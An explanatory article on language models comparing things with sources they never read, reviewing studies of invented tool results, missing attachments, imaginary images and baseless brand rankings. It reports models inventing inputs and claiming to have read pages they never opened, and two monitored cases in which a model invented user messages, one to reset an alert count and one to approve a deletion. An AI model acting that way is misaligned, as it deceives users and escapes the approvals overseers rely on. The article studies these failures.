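# Language models that compare things with sources they never accessed

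## What is a comparison with an unread source?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, and people use the assistants to compare things, such as a draft essay with a published book, a job offer with the going rate, or five vacuum cleaners with one another. The assistant usually gives a comparison. Sometimes it has the text of only one of the things, or of none, but the answer reads the same as if it had the text of them all.

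In an invented example, the owner of a small payroll company pastes its privacy notice (the document that tells people what personal data a company collects and why) into a chat and asks whether it is any good. The assistant replies that the notice is well organized, that it states how long the company keeps records, and that it is clearer than the notices of two larger competitors, Tarnfield and Osmery. The owner did not paste in either competitor's notice, and the assistant did not look them up. Anyone can check the remarks about organization and record-keeping against the pasted text, but the conversation contains no evidence for or against the comparison with Tarnfield and Osmery.

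### What the model has to go on

The context is everything the model can read while it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far, any attached files and whatever its tools have returned. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likens the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. Model memory is what the model retains from that training text. Most of it comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which the model is trained to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. Later stages, called post-training, turn this predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they ranked higher.

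A tool is a program the model can call while it answers, such as a web search or a file reader. Retrieval means fetching documents with a search or another tool and putting their text in the context. A model has access to a source only if the relevant part of the source was in the context when the model made its claim. So an assistant that never used its search tool has no more access to Osmery's notice than an assistant with no tools.

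*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes "parametric" models, which answer from what they learned in training, from tool-augmented models, which consult outside sources when they answer. One product can do both, searching for one question and answering the next from memory. Users may not be able to tell from the wording of a comparison whether the product searched or relied on memory.

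### The parts of a comparison

A comparative claim ranks one thing above, below or level with another on some criterion. Researchers who extract opinions from product reviews have analysed such sentences for twenty years, and *Unveiling Comparative Sentiments in Vietnamese Product Reviews* (2024) credits the first scheme to Jindal and Liu in 2006. *Comparative Opinion Mining in Product Reviews* (2024) uses a version with five slots: the subject, the object it is compared with, the aspect, the words that express the relation, and the type of comparison ("better", "best", "as good as" or merely "different from"). Four parts are enough here: thing A, thing B, a criterion and a verdict. The five slots don't cover whether the writer had ever seen the object, which matters here.

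Each part needs its own evidence. For thing A, the assistant has the full text of the payroll company's notice. For thing B, it needs the right version of the right Tarnfield notice, since a company may publish separate notices for customers, job applicants and app users and revise each one every year. The criterion needs a meaning that applies to both sides. "Clearer" might mean shorter sentences, plainer words, or a quicker way for customers to find out how to have data deleted, and a notice can do well on one of these and badly on another.

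Whether the pasted notice is clearer than Tarnfield's depends on both notices. Reading the pasted one carefully shows how clear it is, but not how clear Tarnfield's is. The evidence therefore settles the comparison only if the pasted notice is clearer than Tarnfield's could be, given what the model knows. Evidence like this is occasionally available for other criteria, such as length, since a forty-word notice is almost certainly shorter than a bank's, but it is seldom available for clarity.

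In a longer list, one unread source affects more comparisons. A ranking of five products contains ten pairwise comparisons, and if the model has read nothing about one of them, four of those comparisons have no support. Calling a product "the best on the market" is even harder to support, because it compares the product with others that nobody in the conversation has named.

A comparison is unsupported, even if it is true, when the evidence about at least one of the things being compared is neither in the model's context nor reliably in its memory.

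### Four cases of access

How much a comparison can rest on depends on where the missing source stands.

| Where the source stands | Tarnfield's notice in the invented example | What a comparison can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | The owner pastes it in as well | The text itself |
| Absent but well remembered | It is a famous text that many web pages quote at length | Recall of its wording or detailed content |
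| Known by name or reputation only | The training data held news stories about Tarnfield and little or nothing of its notice | Guesses from what Tarnfield is like as a company |
| Out of reach | It is private, unknown, newer than the training data, or nonexistent | What notices of this kind usually contain |

A model that has the source in its context can make a supported comparison, but it can still misread the text. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for made-up content, calls output that conflicts with the input context "intrinsic" hallucination and output that conflicts with the training data "extrinsic" hallucination. A narrower term, "input hallucination", means misstating what is in the context, and its extreme form is describing a file that nobody attached.

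Memory is a legitimate basis for a comparison when it is good enough, but models remember sources to different degrees, and one model may know a source that another does not. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, without retrieval, one open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other named things. A language model graded the answers and counted a name as recognized only if the answer contained a specific, correct fact that the question did not give away. On average, 92% of the models recognized a named machine-learning method, 40% an ordinary working researcher, and 9% an author listed on the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's document describing that model's testing.

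Recognition also takes only one correct fact. A model could count as recognizing Tarnfield by naming its founder, without knowing how Tarnfield words its section on deleting data. High recognition scores are evidence that a model has heard of something, but the model would need to know much more to judge whether one text is "clearer" than another.

A familiar name about which a model has little information may be more dangerous than an unfamiliar one, because the model may be more likely to invent an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, that by default made it reply that it had too little information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activated a "known entities" feature that suppressed this default. The made-up name Michael Batkin did not, so the model declined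 to answer. Sometimes the model recognized a name but had no other information about the person. Recognition could still suppress the default, and the model then invented an answer. The work covered only questions about people, in one model, and whether company documents behave the same way is a guess. If they do, a model is more likely to invent claims about a well-known competitor such as Osmery than about an unknown firm.

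A model cannot draw on memory of a source that was out of reach, but its output may still look informed. Li and Shi also tested fictional entities. Recognition stayed at or below 2% for fictional people and artifacts, as it should, but reached 6% for fictional papers, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper would contain. Privacy notices should be easier to guess than papers because nearly all of them list the data collected, the purposes and an address for complaints. An assistant can therefore describe Osmery's notice in broadly correct terms without any memory of it.

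A subtler problem is that the model's memory of a source may be out of date. *HalluLens* does not class an answer as hallucination merely because the world has changed since training. That is a fair way to judge the model, but it doesn't help the payroll company much. If Osmery rewrote its notice last spring, an accurate memory of the old text is evidence about a document that Osmery no longer publishes.

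### True and still unsupported

Suppose Tarnfield's notice really is a mess. Then "clearer than Tarnfield's" is true, but the assistant had no information that would have led it to write something else if Tarnfield's notice had been excellent. The answer was correct by luck, and the owner, who may be about to tell a client that the company's notice beats the competition, has no way of knowing that.

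*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) recreates this situation with a small table of five candidates. The model must say whether exactly one of them qualifies. One decisive entry is labelled "not supplied", which the instructions define as unknown, and the model could fill it in with a single tool call. A separate program decides whether an answer is supported by trying every permitted value for the missing entry. If different values give different correct answers, a model that names a winner without checking has made an unsupported claim. This is the test c(A) > u in another form, since both check whether the conclusion holds whatever the missing evidence turns out to be.

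Bronder then completed each table in two hidden ways, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong. In an experiment with 64 tables where the answer depended on the missing entry, the model Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers for 21. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident, so a grader who checked only correctness would have marked those eleven as successes. The tables are artificial, and a second model in a related experiment with 512 responses made the tool call every time, so these counts don't show how often assistants make unsupported comparisons about real documents. The method of judging a claim by the evidence behind it still applies to those documents.

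An answer can also be true but contradict the text the model was supposed to use. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context dates Google's founding to 2001, and the answer correctly gives 1998. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates checking factual accuracy, which requires an outside authority, from checking for hallucination, which on one definition requires only comparing the answer with the evidence meant for it.

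*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) uses a stricter standard than the definition above. It tests models on questions that the supplied material only partly covers, and it counts any added claim as unsupported, even a true one, unless that material supports it. This standard makes sense for a customer-service bot that must stick to its manual, for example, but it is too strict for comparisons in general. It would fault an assistant for saying from memory that a pasted contract is longer than the Lord's Prayer. But if reliable memory is allowed, somebody has to determine what is reliably in memory, which is much harder than checking what is in the context.

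### Claims of access, stated and implied

An assistant that writes "I read Tarnfield's notice, and yours is clearer" claims both that it read the notice and that the user's is clearer. If Tarnfield's notice was never in the context, the first claim is false even if the second is true. An explicit claim to have read something is easy to check against a record of the conversation and the tool calls.

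More often the claim of access is only implied. Philosophers of language have studied this effect in ordinary speech. Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, points out that calling a crème caramel delicious leads listeners to assume that the speaker has tasted it, and that calling a film hilarious suggests having seen it. Saying that the dessert contains cardamom doesn't suggest how the speaker found out. Calling the dessert "not delicious" also suggests that the speaker has tasted it, and "everything on the dessert table is delicious" implies that the speaker tried everything.

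Ninan mainly discusses food and does not include "clearer" among the examples, but the word seems to behave like "hilarious". If a colleague called one notice clearer than another and then admitted to never having opened the second, we would expect an explanation. By the same reasoning, "the clearest of the three" suggests that the speaker has read all three.

The comparison in "among the strongest I have seen" is partly stated and partly implied, because the speaker claims to have seen other examples but doesn't name any. When a lawyer who reviews privacy notices for a living uses the phrase, it refers to real experience that a client could ask about. If an assistant has only one notice in its context, the phrase can refer only to its training data, and the user can't tell from it which notices those data included or how well the model retained them.

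Ninan also shows how speakers cancel the implication, by saying "I'd heard that the crème caramel is delicious" or "it must have been delicious". An assistant's nearest equivalent is a basis statement, a sentence that says what a claim is based on, such as "from memory; I have not opened either notice". A hedge such as "probably clearer than Tarnfield's" lowers the stated confidence without withdrawing the claim or giving its source, and the graders in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* would still count it as a claim. Abstention means declining to make the claim, whether by refusing, saying "I don't know" or asking the owner for the missing notices.

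Leaving out the basis is what *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls provenance omission, the failure to disclose that information "is generated rather than retrieved". The paper's example is a question about what a given source contains, where the user may assume that the model consulted it. The paper lists provenance omission under claims about sources, in a taxonomy that sorts misleading model output by what it misleads people about, by the mechanism, and by how far the output serves a goal of the model's. The mechanisms are fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant truths) and pragmatic distortion (misleading with statements that are technically true). The unqualified remark about Tarnfield and Osmery closely fits provenance omission. "I read Tarnfield's notice" would be fabrication, and "among the strongest I have seen" is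 arguably pragmatic distortion.

Shi and colleagues call all of this deception, but their definition does not require intent. It covers output that systematically produces or maintains false beliefs. They use the label "strategic" only when there is evidence that the model selected the misleading output to advance an objective. Nothing in the privacy-notice example requires that label.

The omission can do harm because many users don't assume that assistants answer from memory. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a survey in which 45% of respondents thought that an AI system answers a prompt by looking up the exact answer in a database, while 28% chose the description the survey treated as correct, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Regular users did no better. The question is crude, because assistants with search tools do look some things up, but this makes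 it harder for a user to tell when one has not. Users may not be able to tell from the tone either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 presented a ranked analysis of likely reviewer criticisms as confidently as its measured results, although the analysis relied on a study structure it had not verified.

Unsupported comparison overlaps with three better-known failures: factual errors, invented citations and flattery. Unlike a factual error, an unsupported comparison may be true. An invented citation points to a work that does not exist, but Tarnfield's notice may be real and easy to open. Flattery, which training can encourage, tells users what they want to hear, but an assistant can also make a baseless comparison that the user would not want to hear, such as telling the owner that Tarnfield's notice is better.

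Researchers have measured related problems far more than comparisons with unread sources. Of the 50 benchmarks (standard tests) that Shi and colleagues surveyed, 21 cover factual claims about the world and only three cover claims about sources. All three concern citations, and none tests whether a model discloses that it never opened the document it is judging.

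## How often do models answer about files and images they were not given?

Suppose the owner of the payroll company asks the assistant to summarize "the attached notice from Osmery" and forgets to attach it. The assistant should reply that nothing is attached. Prompts like this are the cleanest available way to measure how often models answer without a source, because the prompt's writer knows the material is absent and the grader doesn't have to work out what the model remembers.

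### Missing tools and missing files

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two sets of 500 prompts. Each prompt in one set asks the model to run code, read a file, run a shell command or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. Each prompt in the other set refers to text that was never filled into a template, an attachment the user didn't include, or an earlier conversation that never happened.

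An honest response states that the tool is unavailable or asks for whatever is missing. In the tool set, Anthropic counts a hallucination when the model leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up its output. In the transcripts, earlier Claude models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result that could pass for a real response from a shell or database. Mythos Preview more often replied that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command that users could run themselves.

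Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives results for four models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Fable 5 is the general release with extra safeguards. Anthropic reports the share of prompts on which a model did not hallucinate. The table shows the share on which it did, calculated by subtracting Anthropic's figures from 100.

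| Model, in order of release | Made up a tool result | Made up a missing file, text or earlier chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

Older models did much worse on the prompts with missing tools. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that transcribes the charts in the April card, Opus 4.6 made up a result on 74% of those prompts, Opus 4.5 on 65% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 on 38%. The best earlier model on the prompts with missing references, Sonnet 4.6, failed on 19% of them.

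Readers can easily get these numbers backwards. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a news article, correctly gives Opus 4.7 scores of 89.5% and 91.8%, but describes them as "input hallucination rates around 90 percent" when they are the rates at which the model did not hallucinate. The article also calls these scores similar to OpenAI's figures of 5.8% with browsing and 10.9% without, but OpenAI's figures count responses containing incorrect information, which is a different failure on different prompts.

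Some of the gaps in the table are too small to matter. If Anthropic ran each prompt once, a failure rate of 9% on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on missing references is well within that, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 notes that their confidence intervals overlap. The jump to 18% for Mythos 5 is far too large to be noise.

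### How the choice of prompts inflates one model's rate

The 74% for Opus 4.6 makes the model look worse than it would on unselected prompts, because Anthropic kept prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. It did this to make the test hard for future models.

This effect can be large. If two models each make something up on 10% of 10,000 candidate prompts, their failures are unrelated, and a tester keeps only the 1,000 prompts that tripped the first model, then the first model will fail on nearly all of the test and the second on about 10% of it. The first would appear to make things up almost ten times as often, though both had the same failure rate on the full set. In practice, Opus 4.6 still answered 26% of the tool prompts honestly, so either the filter was loose or the model doesn't give the same answer every time.

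Some of the drop from 74% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for Mythos Preview must therefore come from how Anthropic picked the prompts, but the published numbers don't show how much. Opus 4.5 may share many of Opus 4.6's weaknesses, in which case its 65% is inflated too.

Anthropic's documents also differ on which prompts it filtered. In April, Anthropic attached the warning about filtering to both charts, but in the two later cards it attached it only to the set with missing tools. If the later wording is right, the results for missing references give the fairer comparison between Opus 4.6 and its successors.

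The filter also affects the newer models' results. Mythos 5 made up a result on 13% of the prompts that needed a missing tool, but those prompts were chosen for difficulty, so the rate on ordinary requests of this kind is probably lower. These tests also don't measure how often users forget an attachment, which we would need to know to estimate the number of bad answers in daily use.

### A newer model that did worse

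Mythos 5 knew more than its predecessors, but it made up missing material three times as often as Mythos Preview. On questions that test factual recall without tools, Mythos 5 improved mainly by answering more questions correctly, while Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by declining when it was unsure. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps when it knows the answer but also leads it to make up material it was not given.

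This plausible explanation fits only part of the data. A general inclination to answer should have raised both failure rates, but Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview when tools were missing (13% against 15%). Opus 4.8, which readily abstained on factual questions, was no better than Opus 4.7 at noticing missing references. The abilities to notice a missing tool, a missing file and a gap in one's own knowledge seem to be at least partly separate.

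Anthropic classifies made-up tools and attachments as "situational hallucinations", or errors about the model's own situation, and wrong dates and invented citations as "factual hallucinations", or errors about the world. An unsupported comparison can involve both. To avoid telling the payroll company that its notice is better than Osmery's, the assistant has to detect both that Osmery's notice isn't in the conversation and that it can't recall the notice well enough to judge it.

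The test no longer appears in the contents of Anthropic's later *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 (published three weeks after the Mythos 5 results), Claude Opus 5 (July), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September). The September card does report that the new model is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs".

That result comes from an automated audit, in which one model holds simulated conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Such an audit can cover longer and more varied conversations than a single prompt can, but it doesn't give a simple count of how often the model failed when something was known to be missing. It therefore can't show whether Anthropic has reversed the rise to 18%.

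Anthropic also monitors internal use of its models, and in two of the serious cases it describes, the model invented messages from users. In one, someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. In the other, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quote from the user approving it.

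Anthropic puts the groups of behavior that include these cases at below 0.001% and below 0.01% of monitored completions. These figures are not comparable with the 18% because they are shares of all monitored completions, most of which had no missing input, and because the groups are defined by erratic behavior and by getting around restrictions rather than by invented inputs.

### Describing images that nobody attached

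The failure appears to be far more common with images, based on *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford University researchers wrote 200 questions that only make sense with a picture, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without one. The questions covered 20 categories, including brain scans, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The researchers didn't tell the models that the image was missing or give them any other instructions, except for adding "Answer based on the image." to the end of some ambiguous questions.

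The researchers call a confident answer about a nonexistent image a "mirage". To count mirages, they used GPT-5 to grade other models' answers. An answer counted as a mirage if GPT-5 found no sign that it acknowledged the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

All the leading models in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (descriptions of images they were not given) more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. GPT-5 identified kidney and Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle when they were shown no tissue sample, and each described the textbook features of that tissue. When asked about an object in the sky, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

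The judging rule counts as a mirage any answer the judge doesn't flag, so it would wrongly include an answer that avoided the question without mentioning the image. It also misses invented descriptions that contain a hedge such as "possibly", even though the model still had no access to the image. These errors push the rate in opposite directions, and neither looks big enough to explain a result above 60%.

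Small changes to the prompt made mirages much more common. When Asadi and colleagues added the instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", which developers commonly use to make models look more carefully, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply.

The team ran its main tests through developer APIs. In the chat apps, models noticed the missing image more often, until the researchers added the line about attachments. The apps seem to have some protection, but it fails when the user says a file is attached, which someone who forgot to attach one is likely to do.

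In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue sample, 200 times each. Each prompt said an image was included, but none was. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. If a patient's photo failed to upload, the model could still diagnose cancer.

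### High scores without the pictures

An invented description would be easier to catch if the answers built on it were usually wrong. On standard tests they often aren't. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six well-known benchmarks that are supposed to measure how well models understand images or video, three of them medical. They ran each benchmark normally and then again with the same prompts but no images. To compare the runs, they divided one accuracy by the other:

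mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

On a microscopy benchmark of 1,042 questions, GPT-5.1 answered 456 (44%) correctly without images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score, which is the first percentage divided by the second, was 71%. The models' average mirage scores across the benchmarks were between 70% and 80%, so the models kept most of their accuracy without images on benchmarks meant to test how well they interpret images.

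Part of that is luck. The microscopy questions have five options, so random guessing would get about 208 of the 1,042 right. On a yes-or-no benchmark, like the study's radiology one, it would get half right. A model that scores 75% with images could therefore guess at random without them and still have a mirage score of 67%. The instructions for several of the benchmarks also required the model to choose an answer, so this part of the study measures how guessable the questions are, not how often models invent an image when they are free to say that none arrived.

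One claim in the paper is too strong. The researchers write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. But by their counts from a later step, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images, and its accuracy with images was 68.8%. Images therefore added about 37 points, which is more than its accuracy without them. The general finding still holds, though not for every pairing, and the counts may come from a different run.

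GPT-5.1's 456 correct answers are more than double what random guessing would produce, so luck can't explain all of them. Some of the rest come from general medical knowledge and from questions that leaked into the training data, and some from patterns in how people write test questions. To show how much such patterns can help, the team trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned what the answers to such questions tend to be, which doesn't help a patient with an unusual X-ray.

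Privacy notices are predictable in the same way, so an owner who spot-checks one or two of the assistant's statements about Osmery's notice may find them accurate. That is weak evidence that the assistant read the notice or that its comparison is right, since the comparison depends on how Osmery's notice differs from the usual kind.

### Telling the model that the image is gone

The researchers gave GPT-5.1 three of the benchmarks without images again, but changed two sentences of the instructions to tell the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and write down its reason. Oddly, accuracy fell on all three. When the instructions didn't mention the missing image, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of the general benchmark's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

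Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the words of the question when told to guess. When it proceeds as if there were an image, they suggest, it also draws on hidden patterns and constructs a picture to match the answer. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores and did not observe it inside the model.

The extra instruction told the model that the image was missing, but it also asked for a guess and a written reason. That change of task could explain the result, since it can shift a benchmark score by itself. A cleaner experiment would mention the missing image and change nothing else. The result also comes from only one model.

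The version of GPT-5.1 that answered as if it could see the images was right more often than the version that treated them as missing. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the first version, so checking answers is an unreliable way to spot missing sources.

The researchers also cleaned the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% before the deletions and below what random guessing would give.

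The deletion also removed questions that GPT-5.1 had guessed correctly by luck and left those on which it already tended to choose a wrong option, so its cleaned score does not show that it can barely interpret images. The Opus 4.6 results have the same problem, and the researchers warn that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the three models with one another.

### Why the rates are so far apart

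Before the Stanford study, OpenAI ran a similar test by removing the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model gave confident answers about the missing charts 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for its older model o3. In the Stanford study, however, GPT-5 was among the models that produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

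The two results can both be right. A question about the values in one particular chart gives a model little basis for a guess, whereas "Identify the bird species in this photograph" has many plausible answers. The settings may also have differed, since Asadi and colleagues ran some versions of the GPT models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A developer can also train a model to handle the kind of missing image that the developer tests for without fixing the behavior everywhere else. The published figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed, so neither 9% nor 60% can be treated as GPT-5's overall rate.

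Wording seems to matter at least as much as the model. With one ordinary sentence, the Stanford team raised most models' rates from above 60% to above 90%. That increase is larger than the differences between the four Claude models in Anthropic's June results. A tester who happened to use that sentence would have reported much worse results for the same models.

Models probably also respond differently to missing text than to missing images. Training on images mostly uses questions that come with a picture, and the Stanford researchers suspect that models learn to answer from the text whenever that is enough. By contrast, people in ordinary chats often forget attachments and are told so, and the training data may contain many such exchanges. But no study here tests the same models with the same questions about missing images and missing documents, and the gap between 18% and 60% also reflects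 different prompts and scoring.

Newer models do better on average, but not always. OpenAI's figure fell by almost 78 points from o3 to GPT-5. But the Stanford researchers found that the newest version of a model could have a higher mirage rate than older ones, and Anthropic's own rate tripled between April and June. The models in the Stanford study are about a year old, so its percentages are useful for understanding the problem but are a weaker guide to how often it occurs in current products.

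### From missing files to comparisons

How well these rates apply to comparisons depends on what the payroll company's owner asks. If the owner writes "compare my notice with the attached one from Osmery" but attaches only one notice, the request fits Anthropic's set of missing references, so a rate between 6% and 18% is a reasonable guide to recent Claude models on difficult prompts of this kind.

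The rates are a much weaker guide when the owner writes "compare my notice with Osmery's". The assistant may legitimately answer that request from memory, so some answers that would count as failures in a missing-file test could be well supported here. But the request also has fewer signs that something is missing, since it contains no empty placeholder and doesn't mention an attachment. The assistant can also discuss the owner's own notice, so it can easily write a long, mostly accurate answer with one baseless sentence in it. My guess is that models more often fail to notice that Osmery's notice is missing in this case, but the tests above can't confirm that.

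The invented example in the previous section was harder still, because the owner asked only whether the notice was any good and the assistant brought up Tarnfield and Osmery unprompted. A test built on missing files can't detect this, since the user never referred to anything missing.

A different Anthropic test comes closer to the case where a source is in neither the context nor the model's memory. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic describes asking models for the exact command to run software they had never seen in training, with no tool for looking it up. The correct response was to admit not knowing. Opus 4.8 almost always did so, and Anthropic reports a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7, released only weeks earlier. In the same card, Opus 4.8 was no better than Opus 4.7 at noticing missing references, which is another reason not to substitute one honesty score for another.

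The improvement may not last from one model to the next. Two months later, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Commands are also an easy case, because they have to match the software exactly and a wrong one usually fails as soon as somebody runs it. A remark that one notice is clearer than another has no such exact standard to meet, and the payroll company could repeat it to clients for years without learning it was made up.

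## How often do they rank named documents, products and people without evidence?

No published benchmark appears to count how often assistants compare something with a source they haven't read. The closest is *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark* (Nikishina, Anwar and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 15 criteria for grading answers to comparative questions. The criteria measure the quality of an assistant's summary, but a summary can read well on both sides without any evidence for one of them.

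The remaining evidence is some published transcripts, several studies of brand and expert recommendations, and a small pilot test of questions that the supplied material only partly covers. None of it shows how often models make unsupported comparisons in everyday use.

### Essays that the assistant had not opened

In the best-known transcript, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to link in a letter to a literary agent, a ranking that required reading all the candidates. Guinzburg (2025) published the conversation as unedited screenshots in *Diabolus Ex Machina*. According to a blogger's summary, she began to doubt that the assistant was reading the essays when it quoted lines she hadn't written and appeared to open links that didn't work. Gary Marcus (2025) concluded in *LLMs*, a commentary on the exchange, that the model probably never read the linked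 pages. He expected a reasoning model such as o3, which could open some links, would have done better.

A second writer tried something similar and quoted the replies at length in *When The Oracle Lies*. The writer gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, a link to an essay called "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis. ChatGPT replied that it had "pulled the article from Substack". It then discussed the essay as if it were about a 1984 television film with the same title, and listed its strengths and where to develop it further. The real essay never mentioned the film.

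When the writer objected, the assistant apologized, said it had now read the real piece, and described an essay about grief for a dead brother, though the writer never had a brother. The assistant described the actual essay, about how hollow it can feel to build apps with AI, only after the writer pasted in the full text.

The assistant praised all three essays in similar terms. It wrote that the imaginary essay about the film "thoughtfully explores" its subject, that the imaginary essay about grief was "richly personal", and that the real one was "sharp, reflective". The writer could spot the invented brother at once, but the praise alone didn't show which essay the assistant had read. If the writer had linked two essays and asked which was better, the assistant could have ranked them just as easily without reading either.

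In this case the link led to an intermediate page that hid the article. A year earlier, GPT-4o invented a summary when Nilay Patel, the editor of the news site The Verge, pasted in the address of one of his own articles. Willison (2024) explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge blocks ChatGPT's browsing tool. A product that can browse the web may still have no access to a particular page.

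These transcripts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people publish conversations that went badly and rarely post ones in which an assistant correctly reported that a link didn't open. GPT-4o is also long out of date.

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce emailed graduating students that he had copied their final assignments into ChatGPT and would give a zero or a temporary incomplete for any that the chatbot claimed were AI-generated. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 538*, students said the accusations put their diplomas at risk. The university later said nobody had failed or missed graduation because of them.

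When ChatGPT said it had written the student's essay, it was also making a comparison. To recognize the essay as its own, it would have had to check it against the text it had produced for other people, and it had no record of that text. Its answer may have seemed informed because it did have the student's essay. The payroll company's owner is in a similar position, since the assistant has clearly read one notice and it is easy to assume that it has read the other.

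### The same five drills

Studies of product recommendations use much larger samples. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with web search turned off. They asked each model for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They made each request 40 times in separate sessions, producing 1,200 lists.

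The researchers recorded how often each brand appeared and how high it ranked. For the second measure they used the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a brand 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, gives it 0 when it is absent, and averages over all the lists:

mean reciprocal rank = (sum of 1/rank over the lists that include the brand) ÷ (number of lists)

The two measures can give different results. A drill brand scores 0.5 if it comes first in 20 of 40 lists and is missing from the rest, or if it comes second in all 40.

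Each list had room for five brands, and all 240 lists of drills, from six models and three companies, contained DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. The lists of cat food were just as uniform, and the same five cruise lines appeared in nearly every list of cruises. L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer and REI Co-op, all large sellers of outdoor clothing, appeared in no list of hiking jackets.

The researchers then compared the lists with market records. How readily consumers think of a brand was a poor predictor of its prominence in the lists. Consumers thought of Disney Cruise Line more readily than Viking, but Viking ranked prominently and Disney scored 0.015, so it appeared in at most 7.5% of the lists. The best predictor was how often people searched for a brand on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Advertising spending added little to the prediction.

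The lists may still be right. Training data contains many drill reviews, and DeWalt may deserve first place. The study had no product tests to check the lists against, so it can't separate well-founded recommendations from baseless ones. It does show that the lists follow public attention, which may reflect quality but can also reflect many other things. Malthouse and colleagues make no causal claim.

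The follow-up tests give stronger reason not to treat a brand's absence from such a list as a judgment against it. When the prompt described a realistic customer, such as a teacher who needs a tough, affordable jacket for field trips, L.L.Bean rose from 0% of lists to 5%. When the prompt used language from L.L.Bean's own marketing, it rose to 89%. Craftsman drills rose from 0% to 35% with customer descriptions and to 81% with marketing language. Some change is reasonable, because different customers need different jackets. But the models had information about both brands all along, and advertising language led them to list the brands far more often than descriptions of the brands' intended customers did.

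An assistant with a search tool may recommend products without first looking for tests of them. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, search the web while it recommended a brand in each of 42 categories, and it never searched. This was a spot check of one model with very short questions, and a question about a more expensive purchase might have prompted a search. Still, users can't infer from the presence of a search button that the assistant looked up the products.

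In the main study, Parikh asked 102 models to name a running shoe brand, and the most common answer was Nike. When Parikh asked them to recommend a brand and then say which one they would pick, they mostly chose Brooks. The most common answer differed between the two questions in 26 of the 42 categories, usually shifting from the market leader to a smaller or more specialized brand. The models answered both questions from the same memory, so their picks depended on more than which brand came to mind first.

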